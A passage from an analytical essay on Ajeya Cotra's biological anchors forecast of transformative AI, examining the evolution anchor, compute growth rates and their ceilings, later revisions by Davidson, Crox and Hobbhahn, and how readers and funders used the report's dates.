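If Mills and colleagues are right, the evolution anchor needs little or no correction for luck, and a developer could avoid the wait for a suitable environment by supplying one from the start. But evolution could still have been lucky in a way that the timing of its steps wouldn't reveal. Hanson describes a "try-once" step, in which a system falls into one state and stays there. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of nervous systems, where the first design to appear might take over and block better ones. On most planets, that first design might never lead to human-level intelligence, even though it did on Earth.

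### How far the anchor moves

A developer who starts with neurons doesn't need evolution's luck with life, photosynthesis or complex cells, and octopuses and crows make extreme luck between the worm and the crow unlikely. The luck that matters would be in the first nervous systems or the final step to human ability. If one of six equally hard steps falls there, the anchor rises to about 2 × 10^44 FLOP, a reasonable central figure for someone who accepts the hard-steps model. A pessimistic figure is 10^47, but the anchor could be higher still because the steps may be very unequal.

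Neither figure gives much information about dates in this century. On Cotra's projections, the largest project in 2100 could afford roughly 10^41 FLOP, measured by 2020 methods. A requirement of 2 × 10^44 FLOP is about 2,000 times that amount, and 10^47 is a million times that amount.

Cotra's overall forecast would change little without the evolution anchor. The anchor has 10% of the weight, and only about half of that adds to her probability of transformative AI by 2100, so removing it would lower that probability by about five percentage points, from almost 80%. Karnofsky's case for 2100 would weaken more, because it relies on that anchor.

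Avoiding evolution's waste could bring the requirement back down. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution wastes effort on contests between parasites and immune systems, keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and often selects against intelligence because brains use energy and mature slowly. They thought engineers could save many orders of magnitude, but couldn't say whether it was "5 or 10 or 25". If engineers saved ten orders of magnitude, even 10^47 FLOP would fall to 10^37, below the original anchor. The bound therefore depends on how evolution's luck compares with its waste, and neither is known.

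This selection effect doesn't apply to results from AI, because people would have existed whether or not GPT-4's training worked. Shulman and Bostrom suggested in 2012 that computer scientists could study how easily methods other than evolution reproduce evolved abilities. When an AI system acquires such an ability with a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP, developers know that they can get it without the luck evolution may have needed, unless the system learned it from human writing.

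## When the required compute becomes affordable

Estimating when the required compute will be affordable depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by three years, but if it grows 2.5-fold a year, the same error moves the date by about 7.5 years. Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on the growth rates, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out, and her largest known error is in one of those rates.

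### Three rates and their ceilings

Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, writes effective compute as a product:

effective compute = algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Cotra projected each factor separately and set a limit on each. The rates below apply from 2025, and the limits come from Epoch AI's guide to her report.

| Factor | Growth per year | Ceiling |
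|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.41 times | 1% of the GDP of the largest country |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32 times | A millionfold gain |
| Algorithms | 1.26 to 1.41 times | Different for each anchor |

With algorithms in the middle of that range, the rates multiply to about 2.46 a year.

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to grow much faster at first, rising a thousandfold between 2020 and 2025, to $1 billion. At the compute prices she assumed, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

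She defended the limit on spending by pointing to past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. If American GDP grows by 3% a year from about $21 trillion in 2020, spending reaches the limit in about 2042, at about $400 billion for a single run. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy. The price of compute stops falling after twenty halvings, in about 2070.

### Crox's check on the rates

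Davidson's main addition was a feedback effect that Cotra had left out, in which AI systems speed up research before they can do all cognitive work. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, AI systems take over a growing share of this work, which brings forward the date when one can do all of it. His best guess is that such a system needs 10,000 times the effective compute of one that can readily do 20%. According to Astral Codex Ten, this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

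In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI, and in February 2026 Alexander used the comparison to explain why Cotra's date now looks late. Physical compute was growing 3.6-fold a year and better algorithms were making each FLOP 3.0 times as productive each year, so effective compute was growing about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. They came close on spending and price, but they left out the length of training runs and expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year instead of 200%.

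The expected growth factor of 3.6 a year is hard to reproduce. Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth in physical compute, while Cotra's own rates give 2.46 a year after 2025 and almost 7 a year for the five years before, when she expected spending to rise a thousandfold. Crox put the measured growth at a factor of about 12 a year and Davidson's assumption at about 2.5. The yearly error is therefore a factor of three to five. Algorithms account for between half and three quarters of that error, measured in orders of magnitude.

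Alexander adds that Crox's recalculation gives AGI in 2030, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. Crox's calculation supports a weaker claim. He started from 2040, which he took from Davidson's model, and faster growth rates moved the date to late 2034. To reach 2030, he also lowered the requirement from 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms to 2 × 10^32. He called this the more debatable of his two changes, and he inferred the lower figure from his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

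Crox attributes about half of the total shift to the growth rates. The other half comes from a lower estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires, which data on prices or algorithms cannot confirm.

### Why one ImageNet study misled

Cotra's main source on algorithms is a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

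The fixed target was a problem because matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and once a system can do an easy task with little compute, researchers have little left to save. Alexander reports that later research found the apparent speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show the same pattern in language models, where the Transformer's advantage over the older design grew as the target got harder. Developers of frontier models work on hard tasks, where recent inventions save the most compute.

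Cotra then assumed an even slower rate, partly because halving the compute for a transformative task might require separate progress in vision, language and motor control. Over five years, the efficiency gain would be about 13 times at the rate Hernandez and Brown measured, 4 times at Cotra's rate and 243 times at Epoch AI's. In orders of magnitude, about 70% of the gap between Cotra's figure and Epoch AI's comes from her reliance on Hernandez and Brown's study, and 30% from her own adjustment.

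In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that Cotra had started with a date, and argued that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted some other number to keep a reasonable-sounding answer. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because only one study of algorithmic progress existed. That slightly overstates the case, since Cotra named a second paper, Grace (2013), though she didn't examine it in detail because most of it predates deep learning. Paul Christiano, who knew the paper, read it as consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra also had figures showing that the time software needed to solve scheduling and planning problems had halved about every 13 months for two decades.

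None of this evidence pointed to a tripling every year, so Alexander is right that her forecast would still have been much too late if she had rounded up instead of down. She may have had the suspected motive, but there is no specific evidence for it.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher but imprecise. Epoch AI's interactive version of the Direct Approach uses a 2022 estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that computer vision algorithms improve 2.5 times a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with an 80% range of 1.75 to 6 times. The model then multiplies this rate by an uncertain factor, because progress towards a transformative system may be faster or slower than progress in vision. Epoch AI's estimate for language models is about 3 times a year.

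Crox lists reasons why the language figure could be too high or too low. Some tuning helps only one family of models, which would mean real progress is slower than the figure. Better training data is hard to separate from better algorithms. The Transformer did worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale, so small-scale measurements understate its value. In his conservative scenario, he used a rate of 1.5 times a year.

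### Dates from 10^23 FLOP

The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP. The table shows when effective compute, starting from that level, would reach 10^35 FLOP and the evolution anchor if growth continued without a ceiling. Kokotajlo's thought experiment uses 10^35 FLOP, which is close to Cotra's median requirement.

| Growth in effective compute | 10^35 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
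| 2.46 times a year (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 31 years, about 2051 | 46 years, about 2066 |
| 3.6 times a year (Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson) | 22 years, about 2042 | 32 years, about 2052 |
| 10.7 times a year (Crox's review, as Alexander reports it) | 12 years, about 2032 | 17.5 years, about 2037 |

The number of years until the required compute becomes affordable is the number of orders of magnitude still to go divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor. For a requirement of 10^41 FLOP and growth of 10.7 times a year, that is 18 ÷ 1.03, or about 17.5 years.

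The dates in the table are less certain than they look. If physical compute keeps growing by 3.6 times a year, the date for 10^35 FLOP moves from 2032 to 2035 at one end of the range from computer vision and to 2029 at the other. The date for the evolution anchor shifts by more years.

Cost makes the last column unrealistic. On the fastest row, about 3 × 10^29 of the 10^35 effective FLOP in 2032 would be physical, and better algorithms would supply the rest. At Cotra's prices the run would cost about $120 billion, which is under 1% of American GDP. Continuing to 10^41 FLOP in 2037 would take 5 × 10^32 physical FLOP and about $40 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Nobody could spend that much on one training run unless AI had already transformed the economy, which is the event being forecast.

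Cotra's ceilings remove this absurdity, and they also explain why her report gives the evolution anchor only about even odds of being affordable this century. In 2100, 1% of American GDP would be roughly $2.2 trillion, which buys about 2 × 10^35 FLOP if the price of compute is at its floor. Her projections make about 10^41 FLOP affordable by then, which requires algorithms to improve by a factor of around 500,000. The median of the evolution anchor's distribution is 10^41 FLOP, so the chance that a project can afford the real requirement is about 50%.

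Most of that capacity arrives early. By 2070 the price of compute has reached its minimum and algorithms are close to their maximum efficiency, so for the next thirty years affordable compute can only grow with GDP, which increases by a factor of 2.4. This adds very little probability because the distribution over required compute spans many orders of magnitude.

Faster growth therefore affects the anchors very unequally. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year until it had improved 500,000-fold, and spending rose at its recent pace until it reached 1% of GDP, both would reach these limits around 2032, after the largest project had passed 10^35 FLOP. Compute would then grow by only about 36% a year, from cheaper chips and a larger economy, and the evolution anchor would remain unaffordable until about 2100.

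The growth rate matters a great deal for the anchors that require less compute, but the ceilings matter more for the evolution anchor. If the ceiling on algorithmic efficiency is also wrong, and efficiency keeps tripling for another decade, a project could afford 10^41 FLOP in about 2041. That would require a total ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, and nobody knows whether algorithms are inefficient enough to allow it.

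### Does the result just restate Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model rests on one assumption, that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is the long trend towards more transistors on a chip, but forecasters often use the name for the falling price of compute that came with it. If that price falls forever, any finite requirement eventually becomes affordable, even a simulation of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so on this view the anchors add little.

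Alexander, who relays the objection, answers that continued progress in chips is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. He argues that the model is still useful because, given that assumption, it calculates when transformative AI would arrive. He also thinks AGI will probably arrive before the trend in chips ends, so how long the trend could have lasted won't matter.

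The meteor is a poor comparison. A meteor strike this century is very unlikely, but a slowdown in chip prices within eighty years is something Cotra herself expected. The objection does more damage to some dates than to others, and the three factors show which:

| Factor | Orders of magnitude needed for 10^35 FLOP by 2032 | Orders of magnitude needed for 10^41 FLOP by 2100, with ceilings |
|---|---|---|
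| Price of compute | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Spending | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Algorithms | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The early milestone hardly depends on Moore's law. If chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2020, the same run would cost about $3 trillion instead of $120 billion, but another three years of algorithmic progress at the measured rate would make up the difference. Cheaper chips provide a third of the growth in compute needed to reach the evolution anchor. With prices still at the 2020 level, the largest project in 2100 could afford about 10^35 effective FLOP, a millionth of what the anchor requires.

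So nostalgebraist's objection succeeds against the evolution anchor, which Karnofsky uses to support his forecast for 2100. It mostly fails against the anchors that require less compute, which support his forecasts for 2036 and 2060. Karnofsky's answer to Barnett is consistent with this, since only the evolution anchor gave a probability below 50% by 2100 when compute prices were assumed to fall more slowly and by less.

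Nostalgebraist's side remark about algorithmic trends has held up better. He noted that Cotra admitted doing very little research on them, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander concedes that algorithmic trends turned out to be "where all the action was".

### Power, chips and money

Growth in physical compute depends on building, powering and paying for data centres. Crox expected the recent pace to last until around 2030. Beyond that, he estimated that electricity would seriously constrain a single run at about 10^29 physical FLOP, a shortage of training data at about 10^30, and communication between chips at about 10^31. The fast route to 10^35 effective FLOP needs 3 × 10^29 physical FLOP, so it would already strain the power supply. The uncapped route to the evolution anchor exceeds all three limits.

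Spending may also grow faster than Cotra projected. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* studied 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 and found that the compute cost of the final training run roughly tripled each year. Cotra expected spending to grow by a factor of about 4 a year up to 2025 and only 1.41 a year afterwards, which is below the low end of the measured range, 2.3. If spending doesn't slow down when she expected, her dates are too late for a second reason.

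Chip supply was still growing quickly in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, shipments of Google's TPU chips through its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters. Because the new chips were also more powerful, the compute they provided doubled to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips. One quarter of data from one supplier doesn't establish an industry trend, but it shows no sign of a limit on supply yet.

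Alexander and his readers disagreed about what would happen if investors lost interest. He guessed that Google, or failing that another rich company, would buy its bankrupt rivals' data centres and carry on a year or two later. If American companies gave up, he thought China would get there two or three years later. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. If Chinese capacity can grow 3.6-fold a year, it would close a gap of that size in about two years, which is consistent with his guess.

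One reader answered that the important investment is in chip factories. If that investment stopped, the amount of new compute added each year would stay roughly constant instead of multiplying. This is a better objection than one based on the collapse of any one company, because exponential growth in compute requires exponential growth in manufacturing.

By a rough calculation, effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year reaches about 10^29 FLOP in 2026. If the largest run then stopped growing and only algorithms improved, effective compute would reach 10^35 FLOP in about 2038 with 3-fold improvement a year, 2059 with the 1.5-fold improvement of Crox's conservative scenario, and 2074 at Cotra's rate. The slower rates may be more realistic after a stall, since Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic gains depend on having more compute.

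### Karnofsky's ranges at the end of 2026

Karnofsky set his ranges of defensible probabilities for 2036, 2060 and 2100 when Cotra's median was about 2050. Most later forecasts are for AGI, which could come some years before AI has an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's, so their dates are slightly early for transformative AI.

Forecasters who expect a fast arrival start from the trends. Crox's central scenario has AI able to do all economic tasks in 2027 or 2028, and his conservative one in 2035. Alexander reasoned that if the length of tasks AI can complete is equally likely to grow slower than its trend, on it or faster, the chance of AGI within five to ten years is about 66%. In February 2026 he put that length at around six hours, doubling about every five months. METR's May estimate of at least sixteen hours was ahead of that pace, though at the edge of what METR can measure.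 Crox's aggressive scenario, also based on the trends, wrongly had AI doing every task by the end of 2026.

Alexander says that people who expect transformative AI later than the 2040s mostly think current methods will prove fruitless. Jennifer Lin similarly worries that a new paradigm is necessary. A reader reminded Alexander that AI research has already had two "winters", when funding and interest collapsed, and that a third could add decades to any forecast.

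In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, answered questions about several of Cotra's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with hers. The superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly than she did, and some of their near-term figures looked wrong soon afterwards.

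The two groups agree on more than their dates suggest, because they differ mainly on how likely it is that scaling up current methods is enough. In an illustrative calculation, if scaling is enough, the probability that transformative AI arrives is 66% by 2036, 95% by 2060 and 97% by 2100. The first figure comes from Alexander's estimate, and the other two are invented. If scaling is not enough, the calculation uses the semi-informative priors of 8%, 13% and 20% for the same years. These priors ignore everything specific to current AI. The forecaster's confidence in scaling then determines which of Karnofsky's limits the forecast breaks.

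| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's range | Below the range if confidence in scaling is under | Above the range if confidence is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 10% to 50% | 3% | 72% |
| 2060 | 25% to 75% | 15% | 76% |
| 2100 | One in three to 90% | 17% | 91% |

There are strong reasons to think the upper limit for 2036 is too low. Crox's and Alexander's estimates are both above it, and only a decade remains in which Karnofsky's "uncertain pieces" could fail to fall into place. Cotra's 2022 median of 2040 implies a probability somewhat below 50%, so a forecaster can still defend a number inside the range, but only by seriously doubting scaling or expecting a long delay between AGI and its effects on the economy. The lower limit of 10% is safe, because a forecaster would have to be almost certain that current methods will fail before going below it.

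The upper limit for 2060 is also harder to defend now, though less so. Karnofsky capped his range at 75% partly because transformative AI did not feel close in 2021, and that reason has weakened a great deal. The remaining reason is the chance that current methods stall and nothing replaces them for thirty years. Someone who puts that chance at 25% stays within the range, and a forecaster with timelines as long as Lin's could still be above its lower limit.

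Evidence since 2021 has changed the case for the 2100 limits least. If Cotra's ceilings hold, the compute required by the evolution anchor still won't be affordable until the end of the century, and this anchor depends more than any other on chips getting cheaper for decades. The lower limit of one in three is safer than it was because of the anchors that require less compute. Only someone more than 90% sure that scaling works would have grounds to reject the upper limit of 90%.

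## What the bounds and stated assumptions changed for readers

Karnofsky defended the biological anchors method for its bounds, and also because he thought it made arguments about dates more concrete. Two people who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can go through Cotra's inputs until they find the ones they disagree about. This second defence works only if readers look at the inputs and don't just repeat the resulting date.

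### Readers who changed the inputs

Cotra published the spreadsheet and code behind her calculation. Kokotajlo later recalled going through the spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was more accurate, and ending up with a median of about 2030.

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, published a full list of his changes. He tried to alter as few inputs as possible and produced a best guess and a more aggressive version:

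| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's speed compared with the brain's | 10 times | About a third | A tenth |
| Halving time from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Weight on the lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% |
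| Weight on the short-horizon anchor | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Weight on the genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Weight on the medium-horizon anchor | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Weight on the long-horizon anchor | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% chance by | 2032 | 2025 | Before 2025 |
| 50% chance by | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 75% chance by | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

These are dates by which a project could train a transformative model. Hobbhahn guessed that building one and changing the economy with it might take up to four more years.

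Hobbhahn's best guess moves the median 16 years earlier, and his new weights explain very little of that. The three anchors that require the least compute add up to 35% in both his version and Cotra's, so the median requirement stays at the medium-horizon anchor. Most of the shift comes from the first two rows. Hobbhahn thought a model could run at about a thirtieth of the speed Cotra assumed, because people learn inefficiently. A person can't read a million books or learn in a thousand places at once, so the brain may have to be bigger than a machine that can. He also thought Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, partly because she left out the software that gets more work out of each chip and the help that AI systems give researchers.

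Hobbhahn cut the evolution anchor because gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary search, and because developers can skip large parts of evolution by training a model on human knowledge. These reasons weaken the anchor as a forecast but hardly affect it as an upper bound. His weights add up to 90%, as Cotra's do, so he also gives a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less is enough. He raises the chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less is enough from 80% to 87%.

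He later found a mistake in the one change he had made that moved the date later, which was to assume slower hardware progress. He had measured that progress with a number format that AI developers had largely stopped using. Once he allowed for the formats and specialised chip components they do use, hardware was improving faster than Moore's law. By December 2023 he thought even his aggressive version was too cautious, and his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier.

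Stated assumptions let Hobbhahn identify which input he had got wrong, and let Crox later compare each growth rate with data and trace much of Cotra's error to algorithms. A forecast based on a general sense of the field can't be corrected this way. Under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter reconstructed Yudkowsky's dates from a 2017 bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030 and a December 2022 tweet about whether newly conceived children would live to attend kindergarten. Both were partly jokes, and the commenter argued that nobody should give a forecaster more credit for joking predictions than for a 100-page report. Yudkowsky answered that "I don't know" is better than a lot of wrong claims.

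A critic also asked Kokotajlo why he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the numbers afterwards, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Hobbhahn says he collected his disagreements before he knew where they would lead. His change to hardware pushed toward a later date, which is some evidence for that.

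But the critic's suspicion fits one column that Hobbhahn published and the table above omits, his "independent impression", which has a median of 2041. He wanted it to reflect wars, pandemics and economic crises. Cotra's model has no input for these, so he adjusted the anchor weights until the final distribution looked right to him, and he told readers to ignore those weights. Other people can't dispute the inputs one by one when someone has set them this way.

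### Readers who had treated the anchors as minimums

Karnofsky wrote that Cotra's work lengthened his own timelines because it helped him see that some biological arguments for early dates were weaker than he had thought. He suspected that it had shortened other people's, and some had used it to arrive at median timelines of fifteen years or less.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought the report was useful mainly to readers who assume that a machine will need at least as much computation as a brain, or as evolution, and who therefore expect AGI in 2100 or later. The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that the anchors are not true upper or lower bounds, but said that many well-read people treat them as lower bounds, so a careful argument that they are closer to upper bounds should lead those people to expect AGI much sooner.

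A reader who believes that AI needs at least evolution's 10^41 FLOP would conclude from Cotra's projections that transformative AI can't arrive before about 2100, when the largest project can first afford that much. If the reader then accepts that 10^41 FLOP is probably more than enough, the same estimate of evolution's computation and the same price projection imply that developers will probably be able to afford what they need by about 2100, and perhaps decades earlier.

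Another commenter thought this made the report sound less useful than it is. They argued that someone with no idea whether to expect AGI in one year or ten thousand learns a great deal from how much computation the brain and evolution used. Researchers can then estimate the remaining unknown, how efficiently machines use computation compared with brains, from tasks on which AI already matches people. This is a good answer for readers who begin with almost no view, but a weaker one for Yudkowsky, who thinks most of the uncertainty lies in that comparison.

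There is little evidence of how many readers changed their minds in this way. A later commenter recalled that in 2020 many people in the effective altruism movement, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, expected even later dates. The commenter said Cotra's doubts about dates after 2100 helped move them in the right direction.

### Readers who took the date

Yudkowsky expected readers to trust the number because the report was long and careful. He wrote that Cotra had listed the ways she might be wrong but never concluded that the possible errors were large enough to discard the estimate and start again. Adam Shimi complained that the method requires more assumptions than it yields conclusions. Hobbhahn's revision partly supports this complaint, since a reader who wants to check the median has to form a view on about nine inputs, most of which barely affect it.

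The best evidence of how people used the report is a survey by Sam Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary. Clarke explained the motive in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the October 2022 post that invited people to take part. He suspected that few people who quoted a date had worked it out for themselves. If everyone's views come from the same ten or so people, hearing the same date from many others feels like a lot of evidence but is very little. His examples of clear answers were someone who had spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and got 2030, and someone who deferred to Cotra because she seemed to have thought about it most.

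*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey in which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum ranked up to three people they deferred to. They most often named Cotra and their own "inside view", each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them, or more. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed slightly but the general picture did not.

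Anyone could respond, so the sample probably doesn't represent the forums' users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on AI timelines. Clarke thought it might be "cool" to claim an inside view, which would inflate the number of people who gave that answer. The survey also doesn't show that 91 people had 2050 in mind, because Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 two months earlier, and someone who deferred to her in October 2022 may have meant the newer date.

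Still, one reader of the results described the process that Yudkowsky feared. This reader had probably claimed an inside view in the survey, but on reflection thought that view came largely from knowing that Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo had said five to seven years. The reader would have given both methods less weight if encountering them for the first time.

Other people's summaries also presented the output as a date. Karnofsky's table of forecasts lists Cotra's result as a 50% chance by about 2055, alongside a survey of AI researchers, although he had written that the method doesn't pinpoint a year. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* checked that table and corrected the entry to 2050. By 2026 Astral Codex Ten was calling the 2050s the report's "headline prediction".

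Astral Codex Ten and Yudkowsky both describe Cotra's forecast as a prediction about AGI. Matthew Barnett objected, in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, that she had forecast something far more demanding. Transformative AI by her definition would double the world economy within four years. In December 2025, Barnett's own median for that was still around 2045, and he didn't think anything had falsified her dates. He could make this objection because Cotra had written down her definition, but people who repeated the date had mostly left the definition out.

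The range around the date didn't protect readers much either. Cotra let them adjust the inputs, but as Astral Codex Ten points out, the published model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as today's median forecast. Hobbhahn's criticism that the halving times should have been distributions helps explain this. The spread in Cotra's result came almost entirely from uncertainty about the computation required, so it didn't reflect a reader's doubts about the growth rates.

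By a rough calculation, allowing for a spread in the growth rates could have raised the probability of an early date by more than half, even without assuming that faster rates were likely. Cotra's model gives about a 15% chance by 2034, judging from its 10% for 2031 and 18% for 2036. Changing only the growth rates in Davidson's version to those Crox used puts its median in late 2034. A reader in 2020 who gave those faster rates a one in four chance would have put the probability by 2034 at about 24% (0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 50%). This is only an illustration, because it mixes two models.

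### Whether the date steered the money

Yudkowsky complained in December 2025 about the effects of Cotra's report. He remembered Open Philanthropy staff telling him that his institute's funding would depend on the views represented in two reports, Cotra's and one by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

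A researcher whose group Open Philanthropy had funded agreed that in 2020 the foundation's view, if it had one, was a median of about thirty years. But he doubted that this made much difference to its grants for technical research, because people who fund safety work usually plan for early dates anyway, since that is where they can do the most good. A staff member once refused to tell him their opinion on a question because they didn't want grantees adjusting their beliefs to fit.

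Another commenter noted that Karnofsky had said in 2016 that he would not have given AI risk such a high priority if he had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years below 10%. Karnofsky replied that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had been plenty to justify urgent action, and that between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time on what the foundation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031, and says Kokotajlo was closer to the truth in their 2021 exchange.

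These replies make a reasonable case that the grants depended more on the early end of the distribution than on its median. But they come from people with a stake in the answer, and nobody in the discussion examined the grants. Yudkowsky had also said in advance that conceding a 10% chance by 2036 would not count as a defence. He compared it to an expensively dressed expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers that it has a 10% chance of going down as early as next week.

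The published date may have misled outsiders about what people near the foundation believed. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, remembered that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had collected forecasts from himself and seven colleagues at an institute there, and the median of their median dates was 2034. Another commenter described a private talk in 2018 at which close advisers to the foundation asked the audience to keep their short timelines confidential. If that memory is right, outsiders could criticise Cotra's later date but could not see the earlier ones.

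Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked on these questions at Oxford, defended publishing the reports. He didn't agree with everything in them, but he thought it was great that people at Open Philanthropy had made their reasoning public for others to engage with. He accepted that their jobs at a large funder complicated this, but considered it a secondary problem. Yudkowsky granted that the Open Philanthropy staff were earnest, but thought they had underestimated how hard it is to keep the wish to please funders and friends from influencing beliefs about AI.

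### Whether the two sides disagree about the median

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that the two sides might disagree less than it seemed. He read Yudkowsky's essay as an attack on the idea that the report gives a strong reason to expect AGI around 2050. Karnofsky had already said that the method bounds the date and doesn't pinpoint it. So Bensinger wasn't sure the two sides disagreed about whether biology makes a strong case for a median near 2050, though they might disagree about how useful the bounds are.

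He is largely right about Karnofsky, who was sympathetic to anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 between 25% and 75%. That range allows medians from well before 2060 to well after it, so someone who finds both ends reasonable isn't claiming a strong case for 2050.

He is less right about Cotra. She came to treat her result as a rough central estimate. In her two-year update, she recalled that the model's median of about 2050 had been close to her overall view in 2020, because other ways of thinking about timelines had given her little reason to move away from it. The anchors were her main reason for that median, though Yudkowsky thought they didn't support it at all.

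Bensinger sided with Yudkowsky on the usefulness of the bounds. He thought biological anchors might help someone decide whether AGI will arrive this century or in a thousand years, but not whether it will arrive in 2030, 2050 or 2070. Karnofsky's lower limits are consistent with this, because forecasters with medians of 2030, 2050 and 2070 can all accept at least a 10% chance by 2036, at least 25% by 2060 and at least one in three by 2100.

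Only Karnofsky's upper limits distinguish between those forecasters. He puts the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at no more than 50%, which rules out a median of 2030, but his main reasons for that limit don't come from biology.
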